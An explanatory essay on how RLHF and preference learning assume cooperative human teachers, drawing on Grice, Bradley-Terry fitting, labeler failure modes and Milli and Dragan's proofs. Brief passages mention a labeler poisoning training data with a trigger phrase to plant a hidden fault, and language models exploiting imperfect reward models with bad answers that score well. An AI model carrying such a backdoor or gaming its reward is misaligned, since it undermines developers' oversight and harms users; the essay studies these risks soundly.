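# Learning from human teachers who are not cooperative in Grice's sense

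## What a learner assumes about its teacher

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People called labelers, who are usually paid, compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. "Teacher" is a broader term for anyone whose choices, ratings, rewards or demonstrations a learning system treats as evidence of what it should do.

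A choice is evidence only when combined with an assumption about why the person made it. Researchers in this field usually assume that the person is cooperating, and the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) based his theory of conversation on a similar assumption. But labelers may not be cooperating. They get tired and contradict themselves, some mainly want to finish the batch and get paid, and a few may have plans of their own for the finished system. Philosophy and economics are as relevant as machine learning to how much harm this does and what can repair it.

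### Cooperation in conversation

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that talk is not a string of disconnected remarks. People who talk to each other have some purpose in common, however vague, and each expects the other to contribute what "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that moment. Grice called this the cooperative principle, and sorted the more specific rules, or maxims, into four groups:

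- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which rules out both what you believe to be false and what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

These read like advice to speakers, but their main use is to listeners, who can work out more than the words contain. Grice's name for the extra is implicature. In one of the examples, A is standing by a car that has plainly stopped, and tells a passer-by, B, that the petrol has run out. B answers that there is a garage round the corner. B has not said that the garage is open, yet A will take it to be. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

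1. B said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that B has stopped cooperating, so the remark is presumably relevant to A's need for petrol.
3. The remark would be irrelevant if B thought that the garage was shut or had no petrol to sell.
4. So B must think that the garage is open, or at least may be.
5. B knows that A can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so B is willing for A to believe it.

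Step 2 assumes that B is cooperative, and everything below depends on that assumption. If B is a prankster or wants to be rid of A, there may well be a garage round the corner, but A has learned nothing about whether it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that B could also cancel the implicature openly by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", without contradiction. A cannot tell from the original words whether step 2 was safe.

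Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice imagined a tutor writing a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The tutor praises the pupil's English and regular attendance and writes nothing else. The tutor must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Grice thought all of this applied outside language too. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six, and someone baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt. A labeler's click is the same kind of contribution. Grice's sense of "cooperative" also requires less than the word may suggest. The parties need a common immediate aim, but their ultimate aims can conflict. Two people may repair a car together, for example, while each plans to drive off in it and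 leave the other stranded. So a labeler who cares only about the pay can be fully cooperative if she does the comparison properly.

### From a comparison to a trained system

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward that its designer has defined. Such rewards are hard to write down, and systems tend to find loopholes in them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern alternative to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences between behaviors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then extended this approach to much harder tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari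 game, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure for language models in statistical terms, as three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers that people have written. Next, labelers compare answers that the model has generated, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the first-stage model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that differs enough from the first-stage model will produce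 bad answers that score well.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the middle stage with the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. She may have preferred it because it was correct, careful, or longer, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. The reward model can learn the reason, if at all, only from the pattern across many other comparisons.

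The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A's score is higher by 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

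The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the formula gives the choices people made the highest possible probability. If 73 of 100 labelers chose A, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair alone is about 1. The 27 who chose B may have had good reasons or been inattentive, but the formula treats their choices as noise around a shared scale. Liu and colleagues note the built-in assumption that the same preference mechanism produces every label, whoever supplies it.

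Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the assumption that preferences come from a single scale of scores, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to link that scale to choices.

### Three strengths of the assumption

Every method of this kind contains a teacher model, which is an assumption about how a person's true preferences produce the feedback the learner receives. A teacher model is misspecified when it does not match how the person behaves. Teacher models differ considerably in how much cooperation they assume.

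The least demanding assumption is that the teacher is honest but noisy. She has a real preference between two answers and reports it, but she makes mistakes more often when the answers are close. In Grice's terms, she tries to follow the maxim of quality and is not assumed to follow the others. Standard RLHF and DPO both make this assumption. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, states it explicitly and acknowledges that a learner with no information about the teacher's irrationality or bias may infer preferences poorly.

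Researchers have relaxed the assumptions about noise in several ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people still make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. Under that assumption, even a hopeless answer is chosen 5% of the time. Others multiply the score gap by a number β that represents a particular labeler's reliability. At a gap of 1, a labeler with β of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with β of 0 picks at random. As long as β is positive, the labeler is still more likely to pick the better answer. These changes allow for a careless teacher but not for one who is trying to mislead.

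Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same idea covers much more than comparisons. They treat each piece of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with the reward it leads to. With two answers to choose from, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. With a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have left it alone, so the robot should conclude that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. It would conclude the same if someone hit the switch by accident. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the person might end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

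A stronger assumption is that the teacher also chooses her feedback for what it will tell the learner. This brings in the maxims of quantity and relation, and something like implicature. Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Do not go into the water" as an example. A robot could obey it by never moving, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. A robot that considers what else she might have said will infer that she wants it to go somewhere by a dry route. The reader of the tutor's letter reasons the same way, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula, applied to language, is equivalent to a standard mathematical model of such reasoning.

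*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) builds two of Grice's maxims into a learner by hand. People teaching the learner often said things like "pink circles" without praise or blame, so it follows the maxim of quantity and treats a bare mention as approval. Following the maxim of relation, it also assumes that teachers mention what matters, so after each remark it lowers its estimate of every feature the teacher left out. This is sensible if the teacher left those features out on purpose, but the learner does the same if she was bored or forgot.

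A learner can benefit when people demonstrate a task in order to teach it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that a standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behavior got closer to the true reward with demonstrations by people showing a task to someone than with demonstrations by people simply doing it. Learners usually cannot tell which kind of teacher they have, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the literal reading, which treats the person as simply doing the task, is more robust to being wrong about this.

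The most demanding assumption is that teacher and learner also want the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human teaches without being told to, because a better-informed robot earns her more reward.

Their example concerns office supplies. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she thought only of her own turn she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each she gets 1.00, which is slightly worse, but the robot now makes 50 of each,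 worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. So a person who shares the robot's goal, and knows how it learns, will not simply do what is best for her at the moment, and a robot that expects her to will misread her. The result held up in simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where demonstrations chosen to instruct beat demonstrations that just collected the most reward. (An algorithm played the human, so this says what a good teacher should do and leaves open whether people do it.)

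*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to larger games and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational. The method still assumes that the human and the learner share a reward, so it can model a human who makes mistakes but not one who has other interests.

This assumption is much stronger than Grice's, which allows two mechanics to mend a car together while planning to strand each other. It also doesn't fit well with how developers collect feedback. Christiano and colleagues call their method an instance of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences, but their contractors judged clips against a task description that someone else had written. The goal was the researchers', and the contractors were more like employees in what economists call a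 principal–agent problem, where an employer has to find incentives for someone with their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish those models from their own, arguing that misalignment in AI comes "entirely from the information asymmetry" between human and machine. That may be true of a robot whose only desires are the ones its designers give it, but it leaves out the desires of the person hired to teach it.

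### How teachers depart from it

Even the weakest assumption, that the teacher is honest but noisy, can fail in ordinary ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists lack of interest, fading attention and shortage of time among the sources of bad labels. Many labelers earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to put little effort into each one, and some knowledge workers now hand their work to a chatbot, so the judgment is no longer a person's. Labelers who start the day carefully can become less careful as they tire. A person may also give different answers to the same question without being tired or lazy.

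Other departures are deliberate, and are closer to Grice's description of speakers who quietly violate a maxim and so mislead. A teacher may misreport her preference because the false report gets her more money or a final system she likes better. She may also want to sabotage the system. Casper and colleagues describe a labeler who plants a hidden fault by preferring harmful behavior whenever a trigger phrase appears, though they add that nobody yet knew how feasible this was. Or she may be trying to steer the system, which need not be hostile. Someone who finds a chatbot too timid might mark down a refusal she knows to be right, hoping to make the chatbot bolder, but the reward model will be trained as if her label judged only that answer.

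How much harm a departure does depends heavily on whether the errors it causes are random or systematic. Random errors push labels in both directions and tend to cancel as labels accumulate. If half the labels on a pair with a true gap of 3 were coin flips, the fitted gap would shrink to about 1, but the better answer would still come out ahead. Systematic errors push many labels the same way. If those coin flips were instead labels that always favored the worse answer, say because it was longer, the worse answer would come out slightly ahead, and collecting more labels would only make the mistake look more certain.

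Casper and colleagues describe a real case of systematic error in which labelers told to pick text that satisfied certain constraints came to favor evasive answers with little content. Such errors are hard to spot from the usual statistics. The projects they reviewed reported agreement of 63% to 77%, either among labelers or between labelers and researchers. Two honest labelers who each pick the better answer 73% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree on only about 61% of pairs, while labelers who shared a bad habit would agree more often.

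## Grice's uncooperative speakers and their counterparts among teachers of AI

An agreement rate shows how often labelers differ but not why, and the right fix depends on the reason. A tired labeler needs a break, while a dishonest one may need a different contract. Grice classified speakers by how they fail to follow his maxims, and most of his categories also apply to labelers.

### Ways of failing a maxim

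Grice listed four:

- Violating: the speaker breaks a maxim quietly, and may mislead people by doing so.
- Opting out: the speaker makes it plain that she won't cooperate as the maxim requires, for example by saying that her lips are sealed.
- Facing a clash: the speaker can't follow one maxim without breaking another. A is planning a trip through France and asks B where a friend lives. B says "Somewhere in the South of France". That is too vague to plan a route by, but anything more precise would be a guess, so A concludes that B doesn't know the town.
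- Flouting: the speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A remarks, to people who know about it, that X is a fine friend.

Flouting only works if the hearer can rule out the other explanations. A's audience has to assume that A could have spoken truthfully, had no conflicting maxim to satisfy, hasn't withdrawn from the conversation, and is being too obvious to be lying. Then they look for something else that A could mean, and the closest alternative is the opposite of what A said. The tutor's letter about the philosophy student also flouts a maxim, in this case the maxim of quantity.

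The linguist Jenny Thomas added two more categories in her textbook *Meaning in Interaction* (1995). A speaker infringes a maxim when she falls short through incapacity, without meaning anything by it. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Violating maxims*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of someone with poor French, whose odd phrasing a listener knows not to read anything into. A maxim is suspended when nobody expects it to hold. The same notes mention euphemisms for death. If a speaker says that a man is "no longer with us", nobody reasons that he must be alive because she would otherwise have used the shorter word. (The notes add that she might simply be giving as much information as her culture thinks proper, in which case she is following the maxims after all.)

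Steven McCornack, a communication scholar, based his information manipulation theory (1992) on quiet violations of Grice's maxims. He had put people in situations that had led others to lie, and asked what they would say. Most of the replies were mixtures of truth and lies, though he had expected to sort them into one or the other. He concluded that people mislead by manipulating four things, one for each group of maxims: how much they tell, whether it is true, whether it is relevant, and how clearly they put it. Most often they leave out the awkward part. McCornack later said that this was a useful way of describing deception and not really a theory of it, but a description is enough for this report.

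A labeler who writes a comment with each choice can violate all four of Grice's maxims. She can mention only the faults of the answer she rejected, invent an error in it, complain about its tone when the question was about accuracy, or write something vague like "the other one flows better". If she could only click on the answer she preferred, these four violations would be indistinguishable.

### Counterparts among teachers

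The teachers in the following table are invented. The learner takes each label at face value and has no information about how the teacher arrived at it.

| Failure | The teacher | What the learner sees | What it wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | A labeler paid per item clicks at random without reading | An ordinary vote for answer A | Someone compared the answers and found A better |
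| Opting out | A labeler who knows no chemistry presses "skip", or refuses to judge an upsetting pair | No label | Those who did answer can stand for everyone |
| Facing a clash | The instructions demand accuracy but allow one minute for two long answers on tax law, so the labeler goes by tone | A vote for the more confident answer | The more confident answer is more accurate |
| Flouting | Faced with two answers of pure gibberish, a labeler gives one of them 7 out of 7 as a sarcastic complaint | A top rating | The gibberish is excellent |
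| Infringing | In the sixth hour of a shift, a conscientious labeler can't follow long arguments any more and picks the shorter answers | A run of votes for short answers | People prefer short answers |
| Suspending | A tester whose job is to make a chatbot misbehave poses as a burglar and thanks it for advice on picking locks | A grateful user | The chatbot was right to give the advice |

The random clicker breaks the maxim of quality even though half her labels are correct by luck, because she has no evidence for any of them. The tester has done nothing wrong, because everyone involved knows that the burglar is a role. The false inference arises only if someone later adds the transcript to a set of ordinary conversations without labeling it as a test.

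Yanwei Hu, a linguist, argues that the type of failure matters because people interpret the types differently and the social consequences differ. The type matters for labelers too. More time would fix the tax-law case but not the random clicking. It would also be unfair to fire the exhausted labeler for dishonesty, though her record might look worse than the random clicker's because her errors are all in the same direction.

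Grice's "dull" answer to why we expect people to follow the maxims was that they learn to as children and keep the habit, and that telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. A labeler, though, needs minutes to compare two long answers honestly and only a second to click at random. McCornack and his colleagues argued in 2014 that deception is often easier in conversation too, when the truth would have bad consequences. Grice hoped for a better answer, that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has a reason to take part in exchanges that follow the maxims, but he wasn't sure he could establish it. Even if he could, it wouldn't apply to a labeler who doesn't care whether the reward model learns anything. She may still do the work properly out of habit or conscience, or because someone checks.

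### What a two-button choice removes

Speakers can usually signal that they can't vouch for what they are about to say. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Pragmatics > Implicature* lists openings that do this, such as "This may just be a rumor, but..." A labeler with two buttons can't signal doubt this way. If the interface has no skip button, the only way to opt out is to stop working, and a labeler who is merely unsure will guess.

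Suppose 100 labelers see the same pair. Sixty of them know enough to judge, and they split 45 to 15 in favor of A. The other 40 have no idea. If there is a skip button, A gets 45 votes, B gets 15, and 40 people skip, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of about 1.1. Without the button, the 40 guess at random, the totals become about 65 to 35, and A's lead drops to about 0.6. The totals alone can't distinguish this from 100 well-informed people who disagree 65 to 35. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because the expected split is the same in both cases however many people vote.

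Some interfaces are less restrictive. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and dropped the incomparable pairs. But labelers still have a reason to guess if they earn the usual fee for a guess and nothing for skipping a pair.

Having only two buttons also changes how a clash between Quantity and Quality turns out. B, who didn't know the town, gave less information in order to stay honest. The labeler can't make that trade, because her click conveys the same amount of information whether she is certain or has barely skimmed the page, so Quality suffers when she runs out of time. With a graded scale from "slightly better" to "much better", she can make the trade to some extent.

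Flouting fares worst. A hearer works out an implicature partly by considering what else the speaker could have said, and all the labeler could have done was press the other button. The learner also has no step at which it asks what she was up to. When a human hearer meets an absurd statement, the absurdity is a reason to stop taking it literally. In a Bradley-Terry reward model the effect is the reverse. The force with which a single label moves the scores during fitting is proportional to

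$$1 - P(\text{the label that the person gave})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave that label beforehand. Say that a good answer leads a gibberish one by 3. A vote for the good answer had a probability of 95%, so it pulls with a force of about 0.05. A sarcastic vote for the gibberish had a probability of 5% and pulls, in the wrong direction, with a force of about 0.95, which makes it roughly 20 times as strong. The more obvious the joke, the more the model learns from it.

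Enough sincere votes will outweigh one sarcastic vote, and developers can also reduce its effect. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% allowance for random answers, which would cut the influence of that sarcastic vote by a little over half. The allowance treats the vote as a possible accident, so the learner is less misled but still misses the complaint.

A person who read the ratings might well recognize the sarcasm. Grice suggested that the other maxims come into operation only once the hearer takes the speaker to be truthful. Stokke disagrees in *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*, because people routinely draw implicatures from remarks they recognize as untruthful. If Stokke is right, a supervisor who sees gibberish rated 7 out of 7 can infer from the false rating that the labeler thinks the task is pointless. Grice mentions two adults who speak obscurely in front of a child so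 that only the other adult will understand. The sarcastic labeler is likewise addressing the researchers in a way the learner won't understand, but the learner is the one being trained on the ratings.

Long runs of clicks reveal more than single ones. Nobody who reads the answers prefers the left-hand one 50 times in a row, so a supervisor who notices such a run knows that something is wrong. She still can't tell whether the labeler is protesting, being lazy or misunderstanding the buttons.

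### How much cooperation Grice needs

People understand each other in courtrooms, negotiations and quarrels, even though they seem to cooperate little there. So either Grice's theory is wrong or it requires less cooperation than it appears to. The answer matters for machines that learn from people, because it bears on how much they could still learn from a teacher who isn't on their side.

Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, argues that the word "cooperation" misleads readers, who slide from Grice's technical sense to the everyday idea of being helpful. Davies calls this "cooperation drift". A reply can be thoroughly unhelpful and still have a clear meaning. At a party in an English department, someone asks a newly hired poet what sort of poetry the poet writes, and the poet answers aggressively, "Name me six poets." The reply implies that the question isn't worth answering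 because the person asking it knows nothing about poetry. Davies argues that Grice's real subject was rationality, and that his principle can make a hearer's job harder because it allows speakers to leave things out. Engineers had also confused the two senses by 1996, when a team designing a spoken dialogue system treated Grice's maxims as a recipe for being so explicit that users would never need to ask for clarification.

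It is easy to make the same mistake about labelers. A labeler who gives every answer high marks to encourage the system is helpful in the everyday sense but not cooperative in Grice's.

Davies leaves open how little cooperation is enough, and a perjury case makes the question harder. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, discuss the cross-examination of a Mr. Bronston. A prosecutor asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. That was true, but people took it to mean that he had never had one himself, which was false. A court convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction on the ground that the prosecutor should have pressed him for a plain answer.

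Asher and Lascarides argue that Grice's theory can't explain why anyone heard a "no" in Bronston's reply about the company's account. To infer "no", the hearer has to assume that Bronston had adopted the prosecutor's aim of finding out the truth, and the prosecutor didn't assume that. On a strict Gricean view, then, the reply should have told him no more about Bronston's accounts than "I'm six feet tall" would have. Asher and Lascarides explain the inference by distinguishing three levels of cooperation. At the lowest level, people share a language. At the next, which they call rhetorical cooperativity, a speaker makes the moves that a cooperative speaker would make, such as following a question with something that sounds like an answer. At the highest, the speaker also shares the other person's aims. Bronston cooperated at the first two levels but not the third.

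They also distinguish the safety of an inference from its credibility. An inference about what a speaker has committed himself to is safe if he couldn't plausibly deny the commitment later. If Bronston had said that *only* his company had an account, it would have been safe to infer a "no", but that answer would still have been false. Credibility is whether the hearer should believe the speaker, which depends on how far their interests overlap, as economists have worked out in the theory of cheap talk.

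A labeler can't deny that she chose answer A, because the choice is in the log. Her choice also suggests that she read both answers first, but this is only an implicature, and she could say with some justification that she never claimed to. Standard RLHF records her commitment accurately, then fits the scores as if it were credible.

*Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Asher and Lascarides, argues that they gave up the assumption of cooperation too hastily. It holds that people whose interests conflict still have to cooperate linguistically, and that shared background knowledge and the coherence of the conversation can explain much of what they read into each other's words. *The Grice Is Right* (Berstler, 2025) also keeps a role for cooperation, but argues that Grice should have assumed only that speakers aim to *appear* to be exchanging information cooperatively.

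Berstler's version of the bank case shows how this works. Sam, a cryptocurrency mogul, is giving an interview to Yuna, a journalist who already knows that he launders money through his own Swiss accounts. Sam doesn't realize that she knows. She asks whether he has ever had an account in Switzerland, and he says that his company had one for about six months. Yuna's reasoning goes roughly like this:

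1. Sam wants me to think that he is sharing what he knows about his finances.
2. Someone who was doing that would have to answer my question.
3. His words answer it only if he means that he never had a personal account.
4. He expects me to reason this way, so that is what he means.

Yuna doesn't believe that Sam is cooperating. To work out what he means, she only has to see that he wants her to reason as if he were. Berstler stresses that Yuna learns what Sam did mean, not merely what he would have meant if he had been honest. This answers Asher and Lascarides's objection that facts about an imaginary cooperative conversation explain nothing about the real one. Berstler thinks that implicature disappears when speakers don't even pretend to cooperate, as when two people just swear at each other. Grice had a similar idea in a late remark about cross-examination, where he called the common objectives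 "spurious, apparent rather than real".

Berstler's account seems simpler, since it needs only one principle for honest and dishonest speakers alike. For a learner, the choice between the two theories matters less than what they share. Both explain how a hearer can understand an uncooperative speaker, but they give her no reason to believe him. Yuna, for example, knows exactly what Sam meant but has learned nothing about his bank accounts from his answer.

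### A labeler who must look diligent

Paid labeling is a good test of Berstler's view, because labelers are often paid for appearing cooperative. Suppose a platform pays per comparison and hides ten check questions, to which it already has the answers, among the comparisons. Anyone who gets fewer than eight right loses the job. One labeler has no interest in the finished system and wants to earn as much per hour as she can.

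Berstler holds that what people do to appear cooperative is systematically related to what they would do if they really were cooperative. At first, the theory fits labelers who want to appear diligent. If the check questions look like all the others, clicking at random is a bad plan, because someone flipping a coin gets eight or more out of ten right only about 5% of the time. The labeler has to do something that resembles comparing the answers, and actually comparing them may be the simplest way to look diligent.

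But there may be an easier way to pass the check. Suppose that the longer answer is the right one in 80% of comparisons. A labeler who always picks the longer answer then passes the check about 68% of the time without reading either answer. On the remaining comparisons, her labels show only which answer is longer. This is the systematic kind of error, and the checks encourage it. If she learns to recognize the check questions, she can keep a perfect record by answering those with care and everything else at random.

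The relation between appearance and reality therefore holds only for what the platform can check. Tighter checks extend it, but it doesn't apply to a contractor who doesn't mind losing the job and picks the worst answers on purpose.

A platform may sometimes not want to acknowledge that its labelers aren't judging carefully. Berstler describes ritual conversations, in which both sides work together to keep up an appearance that neither believes, like two academics praising each other's work at a conference. A labeling job could easily become one. The manager knows that nobody can check two long answers on tax law in a minute, and the labeler knows that the manager knows, but both pretend that the clicks are considered judgments. The reward model is trained only on the clicks, without access to this shared understanding.

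Yuna worked out what Sam meant by using her knowledge that he had something to hide. To do the same, a learner would need to represent what the labeler wants, how she is trying to appear, and to whom. So although Berstler's theory requires less of the speaker, it requires more of the hearer than standard RLHF provides.

A bored labeler's click may also not mean anything in Grice's sense, since she may not intend anyone to infer anything from it. A learner could instead interpret clicks as symptoms, as a doctor interprets a rash, which doesn't require the patient to cooperate. But the learner would then need to know what causes clicks, just as the doctor needs to know what causes rashes.

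### Whose purpose counts

The cooperative principle refers to the *accepted* purpose of an exchange, and Asher and Lascarides ask whose purpose that is. Some Griceans say that a question creates a shared purpose of answering it. Asher and Lascarides reply that the purpose is presumably the questioner's, and that nothing yet shows the other person has adopted it. In labeling, even the questioner's purpose can be unclear.

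In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers ask annotators (labelers) to do one of three quite different jobs, generally without distinguishing between them.

Under the extension model, labelers apply the developers' judgment to cases that the developers have no time for, and the developers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They answered labelers' questions about borderline cases in a chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

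Under the evidence model, labelers know something the developers don't, such as whether an answer is true or what their community finds offensive. An Anthropic team took roughly this approach in 2022 when it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The team didn't select workers for agreement on those judgments, though it banned a few whose work was very poor.

Under the authority model, labelers have some right to decide how the system should behave, because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone contractor does not have this right. The labelers must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developers probably have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

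Whether a teacher is cooperating can depend on which of these jobs she has. Suppose a labeler thinks that a company's chatbot refuses too many medical questions. She is comparing a polite refusal with an accurate answer about the dose of a common drug, and she knows that company policy favors the refusal. If her job is extension, she should choose the refusal, and choosing the answer would be a quiet violation. If her job is to supply evidence about which response gives more accurate information, she should choose the answer, and guessing what the company wants to hear would be a violation. If she is there as a member of the public with authority over the system, she should choose whatever she thinks it ought to do in future. Coyne suggests asking such labelers, among other questions, whether the system should be able to produce the output. So a labeler who chooses in order to influence the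 system's later behavior may be committing sabotage in one job and conscientiously representing the public in another.

Many real instructions leave unclear which standard labelers should apply. The InstructGPT labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeler could take this to refer to company policy, her own understanding of the words, or her community's standards. Different labelers will interpret the instruction differently, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why they so often disagree. They are using the latitude that a vague purpose leaves them, not being careless or dishonest, but the Bradley-Terry formula still treats their disagreement as noise.

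Agreement among labelers is a sensible check when they are all aiming at the same target, such as the researchers' judgment or a matter of fact. But Coyne argues that if labelers are there to represent a population whose members differ, we have no reason to expect them to agree, and removing those who dissent would defeat the purpose. Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent" because developers can't claim that labelers speak for the public after selecting them for agreeing with the developers.

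Coyne proposes splitting the work into separate dimensions and giving each the model that suits it. A developer might ask pharmacists whether the answer about the dose is correct, and ask a representative sample of the public whether a chatbot should give such answers at all. Each group would then know its role, and wrong labels would be easier to recognize.

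## Proofs and tests on learners that expect too much help

A learner that can't tell whether its teacher is trying to teach or just doing a task may guess wrong and misread her, even if she is honest and competent. Milli and Dragan asked whether it does more harm to expect help that isn't there or to overlook help that is.

### Four pairings of human and robot

In their setup a human gives a demonstration $d$, and a robot tries to infer the reward function $r$ behind it, starting with every reward function equally likely. Each definition builds on the one before. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with everything scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.)

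- The literal human favors demonstrations that earn more reward: $p_0^H(d \mid r) \propto e^{r(d)}$.
- The literal robot assumes that the human is literal and applies Bayes' rule: $p_0^R(r \mid d) \propto p_0^H(d \mid r)$.
- The pedagogic human favors demonstrations that would lead a literal robot to the truth: $p_1^H(d \mid r) \propto p_0^R(r \mid d)$.
- The pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic: $p_1^R(r \mid d) \propto p_1^H(d \mid r)$.

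Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a destination. It knows that the pavement is fine to walk on and has to work out whether the grass is too. If the grass is off limits, every walker takes the pavement. If the grass is fine, a literal walker has no reason to prefer either route and takes the pavement half the time. A literal robot that sees the walker on the pavement therefore calculates the chance that the grass is off limits as 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%.

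A pedagogic walker knows that the robot reasons this way. Suppose again that walking on the grass is allowed. Taking the grass would make the literal robot 100% sure of that, while taking the pavement would leave it 33% sure. The third equation weights the two routes in that proportion, so she takes the grass three times in four and the pavement once. A robot that expects this mild teaching, and sees her on the pavement, puts the chance that the grass is off limits at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. A fully pedagogic walker would always take the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that expects one, and sees her on the pavement, is 100% sure that the grass is off limits.

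If the walker was literal and chose the pavement on a whim, this last robot is now certain of something false. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 100%, so if she crosses the grass the next day, the robot will see something its model rules out.

The score for each of the four pairings is the squared difference between the robot's probability that the grass is off limits and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. The pedagogic walker in this comparison is the fully pedagogic one.

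| Robot | Walker | Error if grass is off limits | Error if grass is fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come out in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where human and robot share a payoff. Write $U$ for that payoff, with one subscript for the human and then one for the robot, where 0 means literal and 1 means pedagogic:

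$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The proof takes three lines:

1. $U_{11} \ge U_{10}$, because the pedagogic robot is the best possible response to the pedagogic human.
2. $U_{10} \ge U_{00}$, because the pedagogic human is by definition at least as good as the literal one when the robot is literal.
3. $U_{00} \ge U_{01}$, because the literal robot is the best possible response to the literal human.

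For this to work, the human teacher only has to do at least as well as she would by ignoring the robot.

The literal robot is therefore the safer choice in the worst case, but the proof doesn't show that a designer who is unsure about the teacher should always choose it, because it puts no limit on the sizes of the gaps. On the lawn, a robot that expects a pedagogic walker does about 0.06 better than the literal robot if she is one and about 0.08 worse if she isn't, so expecting one is better on average only if more than 60% of walkers are pedagogic. That threshold could be much lower in another task. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) describes simulations in which a learner learned a language from a speaker who left things for the listener to infer. Learners with no model of such inference struggled, and learners with one did significantly better.

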